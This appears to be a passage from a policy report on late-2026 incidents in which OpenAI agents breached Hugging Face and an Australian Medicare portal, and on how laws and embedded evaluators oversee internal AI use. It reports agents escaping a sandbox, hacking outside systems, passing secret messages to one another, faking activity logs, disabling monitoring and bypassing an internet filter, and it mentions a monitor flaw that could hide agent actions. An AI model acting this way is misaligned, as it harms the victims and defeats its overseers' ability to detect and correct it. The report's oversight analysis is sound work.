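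However, OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three warnings came before then, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. The warnings it describes are probably real, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but it may have left out others.

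### The Medicare portal: 83 days to an unread email

The Australian government published almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages about the Medicare case on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from these documents. The dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

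| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtains non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia |
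| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, alert Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | The intelligence agency |
| 19 September | A minister's office passes on the news | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | The public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | The public |

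OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident in its own records, then waited at least 29 more before it wrote to anyone in Australia. The government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, which learned of the access 92 days after it happened. The institute might have waited longer if someone in the minister's office had not pointed out that "we will get asked when they were advised".

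Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told MPs and senators at the hearing that the 29-day delay happened because the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

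The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Albanese said the incident's effect on personal privacy was minor. This makes the case a better test of detection, because victims are more likely to miss small breaches.

### What a victim adds

OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing old training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI might not have started that review, and Services Australia might never have received an email about the breaches.

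On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic also revealed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The oldest incident was then 91 to 120 days old, depending on its date in April. The public therefore waited to learn of it for about as long as in the Medicare case, and far longer than the ten days between the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's admission.

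KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment prompted this review, which outsiders cannot repeat.

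Outsiders would probably have learned almost nothing if the agents had harmed nobody outside OpenAI. The company's report describes an episode on 19 July in which agents gained control of parts of its own computing infrastructure. OpenAI found that the episode played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and included it for completeness and because it had set off the alert. The public knows about this serious internal failure because it happened to coincide with the attack.

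This creates a selection effect, meaning that the incidents outsiders hear about are not typical of those that occur. When the developer doesn't volunteer the information, an internal incident becomes public only if it reaches another organisation, that organisation notices, and someone traces it to the developer. Say one incident in ten reaches an outsider, half of those victims notice, and investigators trace half of those attacks:

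0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

Outsiders would then hear of one incident in 40. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies could supply real ones, but each added condition must lower the share of incidents that outsiders hear about.

The incidents that become public are also a skewed sample. They are mostly break-ins, because a break-in has an outside victim with a reason to complain. An agent that tampers with its developer's code or hides the results of an experiment has no outside victim, and neither does much of the internal use that legislators might want to limit. For example, if a law forbade developers to let unreleased models design their successors, a company could break it repeatedly without leaving a record on anyone else's computers.

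Comparisons between companies are also less reliable. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for further cases. A rival that didn't pay for such a search would have fewer incidents to announce and might look safer.

### How far victims' logs can be trusted to do the job

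Still, someone could conclude from the Hugging Face case that the system worked. Within five days of the break-in, the victim had caught the intruder without the developer's help, shut it out, and told the police and the public. Its logs were detailed enough for it to recover 17,613 actions, the first on 9 July. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 28 July (Willison, 2026), 29 days before OpenAI's report. Because its evidence included an OpenAI server, it might well have identified the culprit by itself within a few more weeks. On this view, governments don't need to see inside the laboratories, because any failure that matters will hurt someone who keeps records.

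This argument has some merit. Victims' logs are the closest thing to direct observation in either case, because victims have no interest in protecting the developer. Developers also know that victims may publish, which gives them a reason to admit what happened.

But when Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it did not know who had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the Medicare case, nobody noticed the breach from the logs in the 83 days before the email arrived. Services Australia's staff then searched them to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had admitted. So victims used their logs to detect only one of the two breaches quickly, an intrusion of thousands of actions against a technology company. A statistics portal run by a government agency is probably a more typical target. It would help to know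 how many of the 100 or more organisations had noticed anything before OpenAI wrote to them.

Victims may also prefer silence. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

A victim's logs are weakest as evidence that a developer broke a limit on internal use. If the law had required OpenAI to stop its cybersecurity tests after the discovery of 5 July, it would have broken the law by restarting them on 7 July. Hugging Face's records begin two days later and cover only what the agents did to Hugging Face. A regulator could have learned from them that an attack took place, but would have needed OpenAI's records to show that the tests had resumed and who had allowed it.

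The causes are even harder for victims to see. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents that would examine, among other things, whether particular training runs taught the model to misbehave. It concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What the authorities could do afterwards

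By the time any authority knew about either breach, there was little left to stop. Hugging Face had already locked the agents out, and Services Australia took its portal offline 88 days after the breach. Only OpenAI could halt its internal work, and it stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

Penalties have been slower. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. On 15 October, 86 days after OpenAI's admission, Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It may therefore obtain records from May and June that no victim has.

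The FTC's case is about unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, though, and might not cover an internal failure that affected no customers. The incidents also did not start the inquiry. The agency took its first steps before OpenAI's July announcement, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a *New York Times* report carried by The Indian Express.

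Australia's federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In the deterrence arithmetic, the fine for this breach in Australia is zero, and the only penalty there is the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was their choice and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, whose findings remain unpublished. One recommendation is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of agents' misbehaviour. Another is to explore a crime of "failure to prevent"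 harm by a company's own model, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents.

A reporting deadline could have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case, because such deadlines usually run from the moment a company learns of an incident. It could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI spent establishing the facts, or about a third of the 83-day delay. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had the evidence in its records but hadn't looked. A badly designed rule might even lengthen that period, because a company could postpone the deadline by not searching its logs.

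Monitoring could shorten the delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. If so, the delay fell from 83 days to two. The alarm he described goes off when a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, so it would miss misbehaviour that stays within the company's own systems.

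The Australian review came closest to addressing incidents that have no victim. It recommended exploring ways to encourage reports of near misses as well as actual breaches, such as legal protection for developers who come forward. A near miss leaves no trace on anyone else's computer, so a government that wants to count them has to rely on developers to report them.

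## Reporting internal use to the state: California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, already requires the largest developers to tell the state about risks from models that they use only inside the company. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. So far, the law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims.

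### Who must report, and what

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't require the model to be released, so the law covers a company that keeps such a model to itself and sells only a smaller one distilled from it.

Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. The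 summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives to the office in writing.

By contrast, a developer has to publish a report on a particular model only when it makes the model available to a third party. If it never does, the public may never learn that the model exists.

The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. An agent that quietly falsifies a company's research results would probably not meet this definition.

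Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
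- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The law also protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for internal reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These protections do not cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety role, although California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report violations.

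Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Cal OES must also restrict internal-use material to staff who need it. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to legislators, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. A summary might therefore be seen by only a few Cal OES officials.

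Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million for each failure to file, misleading statement or departure from the company's own framework. OpenAI was spending about that much every two days to search its records for rogue agents. By the deterrence arithmetic given earlier, a $1 million fine would deter a breach worth $10 million to a company only if the state had at least a 91% chance of catching it and proving the case. Fines for several missed reports would add up to more, but the sums are small for companies of this size.

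Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks also encourages vagueness, because a company that promises less has less to breach. A company that weakens its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, which may embarrass it but doesn't prevent the change.

### The first year

Cal OES runs a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Outsiders can't see how many it has received. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. The law doesn't require this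 for internal-use summaries.

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first public test of the incident rule. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the same hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the fourth kind of incident occurred. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the outcome partly to an exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That counted only if it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes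 that judgement first. Snow may well have been right, but a developer that decides an incident falls below that threshold doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone.

The 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery, has a similar weakness. *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a Mondaq note for company lawyers, lists "discover" among the terms that the law leaves undefined. If the attack had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered it. If that was when staff first saw an agent using the internet without permission, around 26 May, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. If it was when the alert came on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, while the attack was under way. If it was when the company linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, the deadline would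 have been 4 August, which OpenAI would naturally have preferred.

Attorney General Rob Bonta used his ordinary powers instead. He announced an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance and made deceptive safety promises, and mentions no claim under SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he challenges, which could cost it far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

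The complaint also shows how little the public can learn from the confidential system. Bonta noted that in early October OpenAI reported finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This closely resembles the fourth kind of incident. The public wouldn't know whether OpenAI filed a report about it with Cal OES or decided that none was necessary.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law's definition of an incident would still leave out most misbehaviour that harms nobody outside the company, although OpenAI also asked for better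 protection against models that circumvent internal security. By the end of September, Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Three gaps in the laws on internal use

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps in each: unclear scope, assessments at fixed points in time, and unequal information.

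SB 53 requires developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but it doesn't define "extensively", so the scope of the requirement is unclear. The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. A laboratory where 20 engineers let a model run experiments every night could plausibly call this research rather than extensive use.

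In Europe, the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market also affects internal use. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in working use would therefore count as placed on the market, since staff usually connect them to tools and company systems. They also think the exemption for scientific research wouldn't cover a model that speeds up commercial development. No court has settled the question, and the Commission official seems to read the Act more narrowly for models in testing.

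A legislature could replace "extensively" with a test of how the company uses the model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Kwon and Casper also consider a limit on the total computation a company uses to run the model internally. A computing limit is easier to verify, but it may not reflect the risk, because a small model with permission to change security settings could be more dangerous than a large one that summarises meetings.

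Assessments at fixed points work poorly for models that change constantly. SB 53 calls for a summary each quarter and lets the developer decide when it has modified a model enough to require a new public report. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its own code every day, each change makes the model 1% better at some risky task, and the company treats any change below 5% as minor. After 90 days the model is about 2.4 times as good (1.01^90), but no single change has reached the 5% threshold. The European code of practice ties new assessments to changes in capability, which is better in principle, but the provider again decides which changes are material.

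Three months is also long by the industry's standards. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company starts to use such a model at a random point in a 13-week reporting period and announces it six weeks later, there is a 7 in 13 (54%) chance that the public hears of it before the next summary is due.

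The problem of unequal information is clearest in the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let regulators demand code, training data and model weights, far more than California receives, but they would have to know whom to ask. A company that uses its model only internally gives them no reason to ask. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could break the bill's participation rule for years unless an employee spoke out or it eventually released the model. New York's RAISE Act reduces this problem by requiring large developers to register, although registration does not reveal their internal models.

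| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | A bill, not law |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Same wording, limited to models with a link to New York | Probably, for models in working use | Duties apply, but the ban on non-compliant deployment starts at external release |
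| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary, normally quarterly | Confidential quarterly summary | A general safety framework, with detailed reports only for marketed models | Materials on request |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Serious incidents throughout the model's life | None in Kwon and Casper's comparison |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Notification of models above the compute threshold | None |
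| Power to check the reports | None in the law itself | None in the law itself | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Regulators could demand code, data and weights |

The last row has changed most since January 2026 because the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. California's attorney general can also demand records, but he does so by subpoena during an investigation, and he investigated OpenAI only after the company admitted the attack.

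Illinois requires more outside checking than California. In 2026 it passed SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor could compare a company's summary with the records behind it, which no California official has to do. How much this helps will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether they see unreleased models. California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and its author, Scott Wiener, left audits out of SB 53.

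### What a useful report would contain

A summary that calls the risk of internal use "low" would tell Cal OES almost nothing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Applied to OpenAI in early July 2026, a report in these categories might have included:

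- **Capabilities:** how well the unreleased research model could hack, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Usage:** who was running the model, how many agents were active, and the fact that staff had switched off its safety filters for the cybersecurity test.
- **Safety mitigations:** the test environment's one route to the outside, and the warnings of May and June that agents had gone beyond their limits.
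- **Governance:** who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and who had the authority to stop it.

An official who read this would have had a reason to call OpenAI before the attack. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a company write a report, with an argument for why the use is safe, whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The official would then have a document to read at the start of the risky period, rather than up to three months into it.

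Usage is probably the hardest category to report well, as companies' own figures show. In 2025 Amodei said that AI had generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, which Kwon and Casper quote as evidence of how far internal use had gone. But the share could be 90% even if people made every important decision, for example if engineers wrote 10,000 lines in a month and a model added 90,000 lines of routine tests. The figure also depends on whether the company counts code that engineers later delete.

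Anthropic has also tried to measure the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. Somebody, or some model, has to judge for each task whether Claude led the work or only helped, and small errors in this judgement matter a great deal when the true share is low. Suppose Claude really led 10% of tasks, and the raters got one task in ten wrong in each direction. The measured share would be:

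(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.18

The company would honestly report 18%, nearly twice the true figure. This error affects comparisons over time less than it affects single figures, as long as the raters and their instructions stay the same.

An outsider can't correct the error, because the tasks, the logs and the ratings are all inside the company. The checking itself would not be very laborious. To estimate a share of around 18% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, an outside team would need a random sample of about 630 tasks:

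1.96² × 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 630

This holds whether the company completed 10,000 tasks or a million. The team would need access to the full list, though, because a company that picked the sample could pick tasks that made it look good.

The number of agents running has similar problems. One agent may start ten others that run for a minute, and an agent that can read a single file is not comparable with one that can launch training runs. METR and Redwood reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the secret message board and about 700 joined the attack, but their investigators could get these figures only because OpenAI had let them examine its records.

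### Trade secrets, security and paperwork

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this information from competitors. A list of the experiments that a model runs could reveal a company's research plans. But that is only a reason not to publish the information, and SB 53 already keeps the summaries confidential and lets companies redact what they publish. Other industries accept closer supervision. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear sites with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they start testing.

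The security objection is harder to dismiss. A good report would describe a company's most capable unreleased model, the gaps in its monitoring and the staff who can switch off its safeguards. Foreign intelligence services would want to read it, and a disaster agency may protect it less well than the company would. Limiting who can read the report helps, as does leaving out technical details not needed to judge the risk. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest sending information about threats from a company's own staff only to regulators and leaving it out of the public summary.

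Paperwork seems a weak objection when the companies have more than $500 million in revenue and must assess their models anyway. Maheshwari and colleagues designed their guide so that one report would satisfy California, New York and the EU, and they advise companies to concentrate on their most capable or riskiest internal model. Reviewing the reports may be a bigger problem for the state. A long technical report doesn't help if Cal OES has nobody who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs more capacity for evaluation.

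The remaining problem is the one Kwon and Casper identified, that regulators need information to know what information to request. It is less severe for finding companies than for finding models, because few firms have both the revenue and the chips to meet California's definition, and estimates like Epoch AI's would identify most of them. The state could ask each firm to list every model trained with more than 10^26 operations that its staff use, and when they started using it. Such a short list would reveal few trade secrets and take an afternoon to write, and many employees could spot a missing entry. The law would also need to protect employees who reported one, since SB 53's special protections cover only staff with safety duties.

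The evidence behind the list is more sensitive. The company could keep it on its own computers and let outside assessors read it there. The state would then have no copy that could be stolen, and the assessors could draw their 630 tasks from the full record.

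## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories: METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That month, though no law required it, OpenAI announced a pause in other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer, when agents had probed US government websites.

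OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge. It gave no date, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the pause has ended. On 16 November the company announced that METR would examine its "largest reinforcement learning run to date", which could be a run that finished before the pause or one that began after it.

An outsider could have checked very little of this. Customers could see that ChatGPT still worked, but they had never had access to the models in question. A thermal image of a data centre would have shown warm chips with or without a pause, since OpenAI could have switched them from training to answering customers. The wording was also imprecise. OpenAI decides which of its models are the "most capable", and "with tool-use" might apply to all three activities or only to inference. The best reason to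 believe the pause happened is that a false announcement would have been risky, because many employees would have known and the Federal Trade Commission was already looking into the company.

To verify a pause, someone would need a list of all training runs in progress and enough access to notice if one were missing. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its systems, could in principle have both.

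### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay of 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match him. Altman called this "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such access should let evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, speak directly to employees, and report incidents.

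On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It sets a lower standard than the September pledges of "employee-like access", because a company could plausibly claim to have honoured it by hiring an auditor to read its safety documents for a week.

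### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees this kind of access. They have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that METR keeps this team walled off from its other staff.

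If the ban on architecture covers the number of parameters, METR's staff couldn't estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by training tokens, and would have to use records of chips and hours instead.

Publication was the hardest part of the negotiations. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. But it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

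METR has the best terms of any evaluator there. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators with a narrow question to investigate, who need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has this status while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators who receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
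- Evaluators with employee-like access and similar publication rights. Only METR has this so far.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. For the first phase it chose METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which all evaluate AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms for each.

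Apollo will place six researchers inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

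The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If one of them mentions in conversation that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, perhaps in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

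Transluce has the shortest assignment, six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. But it can't publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, including those results.

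METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed, and has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

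| | Who and for how long | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| September pledges | Independent evaluators embedded in the company | Like an employee's | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Independent auditors or evaluators | Assessment of safety controls | Voluntary |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | No customer data, privileged material or architecture; redaction but no veto |
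| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Authorised employees only; OpenAI may redact evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing published on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, one of them agreed only in outline | Model versions and records from one large training run | First phase covers only that run |
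| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes close to the September pledge, but OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors do not. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

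OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says the assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

The new terms are still better than the old ones. In 2025, outside testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, according to contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contracts also classed the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

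None of the four assessors is responsible for verifying a pause. METR could learn a lot about the training run it is examining and still not know whether OpenAI had started another.

### What the evaluators have found so far

METR had tried a version of this with several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

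The report concerns "rogue deployments", which METR defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means to start one, a motive to try, and the opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to start one that could robustly survive security measures. METR expected agents to be able to start substantially more robust ones in the coming months.

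No outsider could have reached this conclusion from the public models alone, so the access was worth having. But the conditions were weak, because any company could leave without the public finding out before it approved the disclosures. Four companies took part, and a reader can't tell whether a fifth joined and then dropped out. METR also admits that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships.

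A smaller exercise at OpenAI went into more technical detail. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October, with redactions that the evaluators weren't free to disclose. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

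Between 12 August and 29 October, METR researchers studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR and Anthropic had planned the study earlier in the year, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described it as separate from the embedded programme.

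METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). So progress that used to take a year would now take about six months, with a range of four to about nine. A summary sent to a regulator every three months would then cover what used to be about half a year of progress.

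The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, a pace of 2.0 would have been about 1.2 without the AI:

1 + (0.2 × 1.0) = 1.2

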